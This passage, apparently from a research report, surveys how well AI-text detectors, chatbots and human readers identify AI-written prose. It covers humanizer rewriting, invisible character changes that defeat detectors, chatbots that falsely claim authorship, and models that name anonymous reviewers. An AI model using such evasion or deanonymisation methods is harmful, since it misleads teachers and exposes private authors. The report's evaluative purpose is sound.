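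In English, the later tests still show a gap, though a smaller one than in 2023. None of these three studies included Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai, so they don't show how the best-known commercial detectors perform on writing by people using a second language.

### Ordinary human and AI prose

Leading commercial detectors are far more accurate on ordinary published prose than they are reputed to be. Jabarian and Imas tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with an open-source classifier based on a small language model called RoBERTa and trained on the output of GPT-2. Their 1,992 human passages were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of about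 the same length, for a total of 7,968 AI passages.

Jabarian and Imas scored the detectors in two ways. First they gave each one its best possible threshold for each genre, and then they applied a range of fixed thresholds to everything. The ranges below run across genres and models for the best thresholds, and across models for the fixed one:

| Detector | Human text flagged, best thresholds | AI text missed, best thresholds | Human text flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI text missed, threshold 0.5 |
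|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Results at the best thresholds overstate every detector's accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds on the same passages they then used to count errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, which no user could have known in advance. At a fixed threshold, which is closer to normal use, Originality.ai had a low false-positive rate but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's text, though only 3% of Gemini's. The open-source classifier performed very poorly with either kind of threshold, so people whose experience of detectors came from a tool like this had good reason to distrust them.

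Epoch AI ran a similar test with the June 2026 versions of the detectors and newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It used each detector's own verdict at the default setting. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, or about 10% of the human fiction. When the models worked from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", Pangram missed none of the 297 passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

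Originality.ai had flagged only 0.25% of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's test. The versions, thresholds and books differed. Jabarian and Imas took their novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and a detector's training data may well have included such texts, labelled as human. If so, a low false-positive rate on them could partly reflect memorisation.

*Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) tested Pangram on 45 old books that had no digital edition, which an anonymous blogger bought and scanned. Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and marked four as AI-written or AI-assisted. According to the blogger, all four marks came from material that the AI scanning software had made up, such as a table in Chinese on a blank page. Memorization is a poor explanation for this result because the books had no digital edition, but this is one person's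 check of one detector, on books that had been through a publisher.

A detector picked from a web search may be much worse than the best ones. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* reports the scores of five tools on ten of the Guild's own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored every article 0% AI, Originality.ai never went above 1%, and Grammarly never went above 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, with 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion, and Sidekicker.ai scored every article at least 71%. The sample is tiny and includes no AI text, so a tool that always returned 0% would have done as well as Pangram. The Guild also argues that detectors cannot tell an accomplished writer from a machine that has learned to imitate one. The results for Pangram and Originality.ai do not fit that claim well, since both tools correctly passed all ten polished professional articles.

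Turnitin, which many universities use, reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026). Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested Turnitin.

### A cap on false positives

Jabarian and Imas also applied their proposed cap on false positives to the four detectors. The ranges cover the four models:

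| Detector | AI text missed, cap of 0.5% | AI text missed, cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the stricter cap and still caught nearly all the AI text. GPTZero caught none under that cap because of a few human passages. It flagged about 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it had evidently scored them at the very top of its scale. To get below 0.5%, Jabarian and Imas had to raise the threshold so far that GPTZero flagged nothing. In a collection of 1,992 passages, 0.5% is about ten passages and 0.7% about fourteen. With about four fewer false positives, GPTZero would have met the cap while catching at least 97% of each model's text.

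Pangram's success at the cap also depends on only a few passages, because its threshold was determined by the ten or so highest-scoring human texts. A university that used the same threshold could see a different false-positive rate among its own students, and the probability that a flagged text is AI-generated would still depend on the share of submitted texts that are AI-generated.

### Short passages

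Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of fewer than 50 words, like the admissions officer's paragraph about the library. They had about 160 by people and as many by each model. They left out Originality.ai because it rejected some of these passages as too short. On human passages, false-positive rates were highest for restaurant reviews, at 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. On AI-written reviews and blog posts, Pangram missed at most 7% and GPTZero up to 20%. Both missed the most on news by Claude Opus 4, at 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, but these percentages imply that there were only nine such passages, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero four.

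Some of the AI passages may have been unusually easy to spot. One published example is Claude Sonnet 4's polite refusal to joke about people with dwarfism, which few people would mistake for a blog post.

Free detectors can be very unreliable on short texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set the thresholds of nine free detectors so that each flagged about 1% of human texts, then cut some of the texts to 50 words. RADAR flagged 61% of the shortened human texts. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of them, but the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars' results hardly changed. If the admissions officer used RADAR with a threshold chosen for whole essays, a flag on her paragraph would be almost no evidence that AI wrote it.

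### AI text in disguise

Commercial programs called humanizers rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. Jabarian and Imas put every AI passage through one of them and scored the results again. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten passages, depending on the genre and the model. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and Pangram at most 5%. The rewriting could also damage the content. In one published example, the humanizer took a news story about a bill that failed in North Dakota's senate and added a court defeat that appears in neither the human article nor the first AI version.

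Epoch AI tested imitation instead. Each model read five passages by one of the 99 human authors and wrote a new piece in the same style, which again gave 297 passages. The detectors missed many more of these than of the plainly prompted ones:

| Genre | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |
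| All | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labelled texts "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because a model had written every word. Anyone who would investigate a "Mixed" verdict could count it as a detection, which lowers the overall miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

Scientific prose may be the hardest case because its conventions leave less room for personal style, making human and AI writing more alike. Epoch AI's data are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. Pangram also missed more of the scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro (16 of 33) than by Claude Opus 4.8 (4 of 33), though these groups are too small to give precise rates.

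### Texts by a person and an AI together

All the AI passages in these tests came entirely from a model. For mixed text, a detector's error rate depends on how the tester defines "AI-written".

Suppose an applicant's letter has ten sentences. A chatbot corrected the grammar in three of them and wrote one other, and a detector marks exactly those four. If every sentence the chatbot produced counts as AI-written, the detector has made no mistakes. If the university permits grammar correction, three of the four marks are wrong, and the false-positive rate is 33%, because the detector marked three of the nine legitimate sentences. If the university counts a letter as AI-written only when an AI wrote at least half of it, this letter counts as human and any flag on it is an error.

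Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much this matters in practice. They had 99 people write essays and scientific texts in an editor with a built-in language model, which the writers could ask to continue or revise a passage. The editor logged every change and every request. After discarding texts with long pasted passages, Dycke and colleagues had 362 texts averaging 459 words, about a quarter of which the writers had produced without any AI. Because they knew the history of each word, they could apply several definitions to the same texts:

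| What counts as AI-written | GPTZero's false-positive rate | Pangram's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its words from the AI | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half its words from the AI | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| An AI sentence that answers the task directly or supplies a key idea | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| An AI sentence that the writer requested for more than polishing | 54.3% | 60.1% |

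The last three rows all concern sentences, and the detectors' output is the same in each. The rows differ in how many AI sentences the rule permits, and every flag on a permitted sentence counts as a false positive. A finished sentence doesn't show what the writer asked the chatbot to do, so a rule about intentions is almost impossible to enforce with a detector.

Even the 11.5% and 15.5% don't measure how often detectors falsely accuse people who wrote alone. Under the first definition, a text with 40% of its words from the AI counts as human. Dycke and colleagues also counted a "mixed" verdict as AI, so a detector that correctly called such a text mixed would have been scored as giving a false positive. These scoring choices do less to explain the results of the free detectors, seven of the eight of which flagged more than 95% of the documents that counted as human.

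Light polishing by an AI can change a detector's verdict. Shill and Nandi cite a 2025 experiment in which Saha and Feizi had a language model edit human-written texts. GLTR, an early detector based on word predictability, flagged 6.8% of the texts before a light edit and 40.9% afterwards. Whether that increase counts as a failure depends on how much AI help a teacher allows.

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that detectors are poor at identifying which parts of a text an AI wrote when the passages are short, when authorship alternates often, or when a person has edited the AI's sentences. These conditions seem common in real collaboration. In the texts that Dycke and colleagues collected, authorship switched between person and model about 23 times per text.

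### Altered human writing

Robustness tests usually alter only the AI texts, to see whether they evade detection. But human writing also passes through spelling checkers, formatting and other software before it reaches a detector, so Shill and Nandi made the same alterations to both human and AI texts. They again set thresholds to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

The change that impaired the detectors most is invisible to readers. After this change, a simple measure of word predictability flagged 98% of the human texts in one collection and all 1,440 in another as AI-generated. Binoculars flagged 62% and 31%, respectively. The two trained classifiers, RADAR and one based on RoBERTa, flagged none of the human texts in the first collection, but the change also stopped them from catching any AI text.

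Altering only the AI texts would have made the detector appear to improve. When Shill and Nandi compared altered AI texts with unaltered human ones, the predictability measure's AUROC rose from 0.75 to nearly 1.00, because the detector was in effect separating altered texts from unaltered ones. When they altered the human texts as well, the AUROC fell to 0.58, not much better than guessing.

These figures don't predict error rates on ordinary essays. Spelling mistakes and odd capitalization left the false-positive rates at 1% or lower. When Shill and Nandi cleaned the texts before scoring them, the worst rate fell from 98.5% back to 1%, so a detector that cleans its input should be safe from the invisible change. Cleaning doesn't reverse changes in wording, however. Substituting words cut the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. After an AI program paraphrased the human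 texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of them. Whether those are false positives depends on how mixed text is classified, since an AI had chosen the words.

All nine detectors in this test were free. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI altered their human texts, so their results include no comparable figures for the commercial detectors.

### New models, other genres and writers who adapt

A detector's error rate depends on which models wrote the test texts. Plagramme missed 1% of Czech texts by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but 35% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1. In Shill and Nandi's test, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, but on one setting of MPT, an older open model, its AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Such results can't show how a detector will handle next year's models. The detectors change too, and Epoch AI warns that their makers can update them without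 notice.

Genre also affects how well detectors work. Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.97 on a collection whose human texts were largely fiction, but 0.80 on a collection of encyclopedia articles, forum posts and scientific papers. (F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Performance fell substantially when the researchers trained them on one kind of text and tested them on another, and the features that mattered most differed between the two collections. The classifiers had apparently learned the peculiarities of each collection more than any general mark of AI writing.

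Such a peculiarity can be as small as the type of space between words. Al Ali and colleagues trained a Czech classifier that seemed fairer to native schoolchildren than to learners of the language. The children's essays happened to contain non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the share of the children's essays that the classifier correctly classified as human fell from 71.6% to 42.4%, below the share for the learners.

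Human writing also changes, and collections of old texts contain nothing by people who had picked up a chatbot's habits or learned to avoid them. The Authors Guild reports that some writers have already changed their style to avoid sounding like AI. In samples of 100 thesis abstracts from Charles University in Prague, Plagramme flagged 4% of those from 2020 and 2021 and 11% of those from 2023 to 2025. Chance may explain part of the rise, and some students surely used AI. Without a record of how the students wrote, nobody can tell how many of the extra flags fell on those whose own prose has come to resemble a chatbot's.

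Dycke and colleagues logged people as they wrote, which produces recent human text of known origin but takes about 90 minutes to collect four texts from one person. For the admissions officer, the closest match would be application essays written before ChatGPT, but the applicants who wrote them had never read a chatbot's version of such an essay.

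## Chatbots and human readers asked who wrote a text

People without a detector often ask a chatbot who wrote a text. How reliable the answer is depends on the model and on whether they ask "did an AI write this?" or "did you write this?".

### ChatGPT and the Texas essays

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told an agriculture class that he had pasted their last three essays into ChatGPT to check whether it had written them. He tested each essay twice, and ChatGPT responded that it had written every one, according to Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023). He gave the whole class an "X", meaning incomplete, just after some of them had attended their graduation ceremony. The Washington Post reported that one student showed him the timestamps from Google Docs, where she had written her essays. The university said that nobody had failed or lost the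 right to graduate, that several students had been cleared, and that one had admitted using ChatGPT. The instructor later reversed his position, according to KETR, the local public radio station.

A Reddit user then pasted the instructor's own email into ChatGPT, which claimed to have written that too. It added that it would have no record of helping someone draft an email.

If a chatbot claims to have written human essays as often as AI essays, its detection rate equals its false-positive rate, and the two cancel out in Bayes' theorem. The probability that an essay is AI-written then stays at the base rate. Testing each essay twice did not help, because a repeated answer shows at most that the chatbot is consistent. The one confession did not validate the method either, since ChatGPT had given the same answer about the students who cleared their names.

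OpenAI tells educators that ChatGPT's answers to such questions are "random and have no basis in fact". That was sound advice in 2023, but it now overstates the problem for one of the two questions.

### Older models asked "AI or human?"

Baidya and colleagues asked small open models and GPT-4o mini, none of them trained as detectors, who wrote a text. The two smallest models, with under two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.63. Llama 3.1 8B reached about 0.74, Llama 2 13B reached 0.81, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.85 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.91 on Mistral 7B's. All scored well below the study's trained classifiers when those classifiers judged familiar kinds of text.

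The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Llama 2 13B tended to answer "no" whatever the text, so Baidya and colleagues instead asked whether a human had written it. They also measured the model's bias towards one answer on 50 sample prompts and subtracted it from the scores. Before these corrections, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.71, at its lowest worse than guessing. Subtracting a constant cannot change how a model ranks texts, so the new wording presumably produced most of the improvement. Llama 2 also tended to refuse requests that mentioned AI detection, so the researchers described the task as style analysis when they wanted step-by-step answers. People who casually ask a chatbot who wrote a text don't make these adjustments.

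Labelled examples in the prompt lowered the AUROC of all five larger models on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.85 to 0.72, and Qwen2.5 14B from 0.67 to 0.32. DeepSeek did better in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Alshammari and Rao, 2025), where it got 48 of 49 texts right after seeing five examples. It flagged none of the human texts, but the reported percentages imply that there were only about 24, so the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of one in ten.

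### The frontier models of late 2026

Evidence on the newest models is scarce but strong. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They gave each model one text, with no web access or examples, and prompted it to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and then estimate how much of the prose and how much of the thinking came from an AI. They counted an estimate of at least 0.5 for the prose as a verdict that an AI wrote it.

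On a sample of 860 texts, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% on prose, where giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, 94%. Ten models also judged a collection of 36,427 texts:

| System | Human texts flagged | Fully AI texts caught | Human texts rewritten or polished by AI, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
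| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 96.7% | not scored |

The first column covers 9,687 English texts, of which Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. In the last column, any text that had passed through a language model counted as AI prose, even if the edit changed only about 2% of the words, so some of the misses there are hardly mistakes. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of that comparison because it defines AI editing differently. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which has no obvious interest in showing that a general chatbot can match its product.

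The models might have seen some of these public texts in training. To check, Desai and colleagues tested them on 200 stories newer than their training data, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. The leading models flagged as AI-generated between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so this second check measures the models' agreement with Pangram, not their accuracy.

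Desai and colleagues mention one other recent evaluation, by the testing company Vals AI in September 2026, which also found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors. Two evaluations within three months are not many, but they agree, and the first is large. OpenAI still says on its general help page that ChatGPT can't reliably determine whether a text is AI-generated. That warning looks out of date for the best current models when they are used with a careful prompt.

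It still applies to many other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model from July 2026, wrongly labelled about 18% of the human texts as AI prose. A person using a free chatbot may not know which model they are using. The texts in the experiment averaged 751 words, while the admissions officer's paragraph about the library had 34. The experiment also did not include a user who hints at the answer, as a suspicious teacher might.

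In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether an AI had written a story the magazine had published, after critics accused the author of using one. Many people mocked *Granta* for asking. The author was cleared of misconduct, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues call *Granta* "just a few months early" rather than naive. Claude Opus 4.7, released that April, labelled the prose correctly in 84% of the 860 texts, which is a weak basis for a verdict on one author.

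Unlike most detectors, a chatbot can give reasons. The models in this study tended to treat hedged assertions as signs of AI prose, a spelled-out moral as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. But the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. About a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts, Opus changed no more verdicts than when they just repeated the question. The argument from dates was also unreliable. When Opus used it on human texts that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35%.

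### "Did you write this?"

The Texas instructor had asked ChatGPT whether it had written a text itself, which is a harder question. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on this question: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length.

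Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so it could score 90% by always answering no. The average score was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and no model beat 90%. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered yes. GLM answered yes for nearly half of the texts, mostly wrongly. Part of the drop on long texts came from Gemini, which answered mostly no on the short texts and mostly yes on the long ones. The lowest score, 11.4%, is about what a model would get by always answering yes.

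Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten names and asked which one had written each text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time on both short and long texts, compared with 10% for guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four did on the long ones. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so its correct answers about its own texts don't show that it could recognise them.

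Telling the models in advance which ten systems had taken part barely changed the results, so ignorance of the candidates does not explain the failure. When asked who they were, all except GLM named their own family correctly every time, while GLM said it was Claude half the time. In their written reasoning, four models often treated good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude, which suggests another cause. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name because its training data ended before its own release. It also leaned towards "no", reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea. A model that reasons this way may be following a rule about modesty, in which case its "no" is weak evidence of what it can recognise.

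### Why other studies find self-recognition

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three earlier experiments that gave conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own output from other text and became very good at it after further training. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who wrote it. Laine and colleagues found mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

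*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that models which can pick their own text from a pair often fail when they see a single text. In its single-text tests, three small models averaged 39% to 49% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. As a hypothetical example of how a model could fail one test and pass the other, suppose it gives its own text a 30% chance of being its own and another model's text a 20% chance. It would say "no" to each text separately, and so be right half the time, but would pick the right one when asked to choose between them.

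Zhou and colleagues found that the three models' internal states differed between texts they had written and texts they had not written, although their answers did not reflect this. The researchers built a classifier from those states and then altered the states to push each model towards the classifier's verdict, which raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%. The states therefore contained at least some information about who wrote a text, but the researchers needed a separate classifier, trained on texts whose source they knew, to identify it.

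Testing a model on pairs of answers can also overstate how well it recognizes its own writing. If its own answer is the better of the two, choosing the better answer looks the same as self-recognition, as Davidson and colleagues pointed out. The difficulty also depends on whose writing the model's is compared with. Bai and colleagues' models had to tell their own writing from that of nine other chatbots, which is harder than telling it from a person's.

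In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could recognise its own one-sentence news summaries when shown one at a time. The model gave its own summaries a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 of being its work, and human-written ones a probability near zero. However, it was about as confident in claiming summaries by the version of itself from before chatbot training, so it was apparently judging whether it *could* have written the text. When G. had the model write in character, it later claimed 89% of the summaries it had written as a librarian but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. There were only about 30 summaries of each kind, but the result suggests that the model recognises its default voice, which a user can change with one line of instructions.

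Desai and colleagues' results support a similar distinction between recognising a family's style and recognising a particular model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, with no list to choose from. That includes texts by other Claude models, so by late 2026 at least one model could recognise its own family's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. A model's training data can include years of its predecessors' output but almost none of its own, so it has had little chance to learn what its own writing looks like.

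Chatbots can misidentify even the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. When a chatbot says Claude wrote a text, it may therefore mean only that the text resembles Claude's writing.

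### Naming the person

Some models can also identify a human author, but only if they have seen a lot of that person's writing. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

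Subject matter explains some of this, since few people work on any given problem. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about 34 new research papers. Given five keywords and asked who worked on the topic, Opus included one of the paper's authors in its guesses 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus was right 76% of the time. References also help, as Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of published peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, but only 17% of the rest.

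Chatbots can rarely identify the author of a text if that person has published little. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, but did so for only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. Most applicants and students have also published little, so a chatbot cannot confirm that an essay is in their own voice.

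Fable 5.2's stated confidence is informative. When it reported at least 25% confidence on the public texts, it was right 87% of the time. But a user who asks "Which person wrote this?" is already assuming that a person did, and the prompt told the models to give a best answer even when unsure. For published peer reviews that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, the models named the listed reviewer only 1% to 4% of the time.

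### Human readers

Ordinary readers have a poor record of identifying AI-generated text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked untrained people whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by humans or by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They did no better than chance, and brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at most.

Readers' intuitions about what sounds human can mislead them. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman ran six experiments with 4,600 participants for *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, published in 2023. Participants read self-descriptions for job, lodging and dating sites and could not tell which were written by people and which by AI. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author. A model can easily produce all three, so its text can seem more human than a person's.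 The paragraph about the library is a first-person memory with a kind caretaker in it, so many readers would probably trust it whoever wrote it.

People who often use chatbots for writing do far better. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, five such people judged 300 articles. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or run through a humanizer. These readers had no special training in detection. A single teacher who uses ChatGPT every day would probably be less accurate than the panel, because a majority of five is more accurate than one reader. If each reader were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 99% of the time.

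The five relied heavily on words they associated with AI, and also on formality, originality and clarity. Such words become less reliable clues as models change and as people pick up phrases common in chatbot output. Many second-language writers also aim for formal, careful prose. A correct observation about wording can still lead to the wrong author. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because the text contained the pattern "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the test.

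Specific detail is an equally uncertain sign that a human wrote a text. The models in Desai and colleagues' study treated precise facts as a sign of human thinking, yet two of them also described Claude's opinion pieces as dense with accurate real-world detail. The mop bucket in the applicant's paragraph might be a memory or the kind of detail a model adds when asked to sound personal.

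## Chatbot ratings of tone compared with human ratings

Chatbots rate openly positive or negative sentences much as people do. Their ratings match people's less closely for hostility, and least closely for empathy and for attitudes a writer only implies. People also agree less with one another on these harder tasks, so it is less clear what a correct rating would be.

### How the comparison works

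Suppose a manager has written this email to a colleague and worries that it sounds cold:

> I've read your draft. The sales figures in section two are out of date, so please redo them by Thursday. The rest is fine.

A researcher could ask ten people to rate the tone of a text from 1 (cold) to 7 (warm). If they answer 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the average, 3.5, becomes the reference, and a chatbot that answers 4 is off by half a point. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of texts and averages the chatbot's errors.

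In this invented example, the ten people's ratings differ from the group average by a mean of 0.9 points, so the chatbot comes closer to that average than a typical rater does. Averaging removes individual quirks, so a judge that gives bland, middling ratings can land close to the average without understanding the email better than the raters do.

The human average is also uncertain, because another ten people would produce a different one. With this much disagreement, the average of everyone the researcher could have asked could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.7 to 4.3. Even a chatbot that always gave that true average would seem to be off by about 0.3 points on a text like this. More raters would reduce the uncertainty, but readers would still disagree, so no single score would be right for all of them.

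### Sentiment and toxicity

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They combined each model with three prompts of increasing detail and four rating scales, which gave 120 versions of the judge for each task. Every version rated 501 sentences for sentiment or 521 for toxicity. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the human averages. They also tested four older programs that are not chatbots:

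| Judge | Task | Average bias, in either direction | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | Sentiment | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| VADER | Sentiment | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| TextBlob | Sentiment | 0.02 | 1.46 |
| LLM judges | Toxicity | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Perspective | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Detoxify | Toxicity | 1.03 | 1.31 |

VADER, which scores a sentence using a list of positive and negative words and a few rules, had a slightly smaller bias than the LLM judges, but its error on a typical sentence was about three times as large. A small bias therefore doesn't make a tool reliable for checking a single email.

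The LLM judges were better at rating sentiment than toxicity. Only 3% of the sentiment judges were off by more than half a point on a typical sentence, compared with 83% of the toxicity judges. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity. Even so, the LLM judges came much closer to the human averages than Perspective and Detoxify did, two programs built to detect toxic comments. Both rated the sentences as much less toxic than people did.

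Some of the error comes from the rating scale. Ten people can average 3.4, but a judge limited to whole numbers has to answer 3 or 4. Rounding alone would give an otherwise perfect judge an average error of about 0.25. This probably helps explain why the error on sentiment was 0.41 to 0.42 on the two scales with seven whole numbers, but 0.32 to 0.33 on the two finer scales, which ran from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100.

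A scale from −3 to 3 caused a different problem for toxicity. A harmless sentence belongs at −3, but people commonly use zero to mean "neutral". A model that rates a harmless sentence zero is in effect giving it 4 out of 7, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is why the average bias was 0.31 on that scale and only 0.10 to 0.13 on the others. Changing only the scale moved one judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Sentiment ratings didn't have this problem, presumably because a neutral sentence belongs in the middle of a sentiment scale.

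Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, and none was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the bias by more than a third, and adding more models helped little.

These sentences were probably easier to judge than most real messages. Another model, Grok 4.1, had written them to show different degrees of sentiment or toxicity, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. The sentences also had no sender, recipient or shared history. The manager's email, by contrast, contains no word that is unfriendly on its own.

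### Empathy

Judging a reply to someone in distress is closer to the manager's problem, because the reader has to judge how the words will affect another person. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person described a difficulty and another tried to help. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections, and each collection had its own set of questions. The 21 questions included how far the helper had validated the other person's emotions or given unsolicited advice. Three communication experts and three models answered each set for the 50 conversations it applied to, and the researchers also had ratings from crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks).

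The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. On the typical question, two experts agreed with each other at 0.58, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts at 0.60, and crowdworkers agreed with them at 0.33. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as the experts.

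The comparison slightly favours the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another single expert but compared the model with the median of all three, which is a steadier target. The model's prompt also included three examples that experts had scored. The experts co-wrote the paper, and two of them had worked together, so a different panel might have agreed less. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

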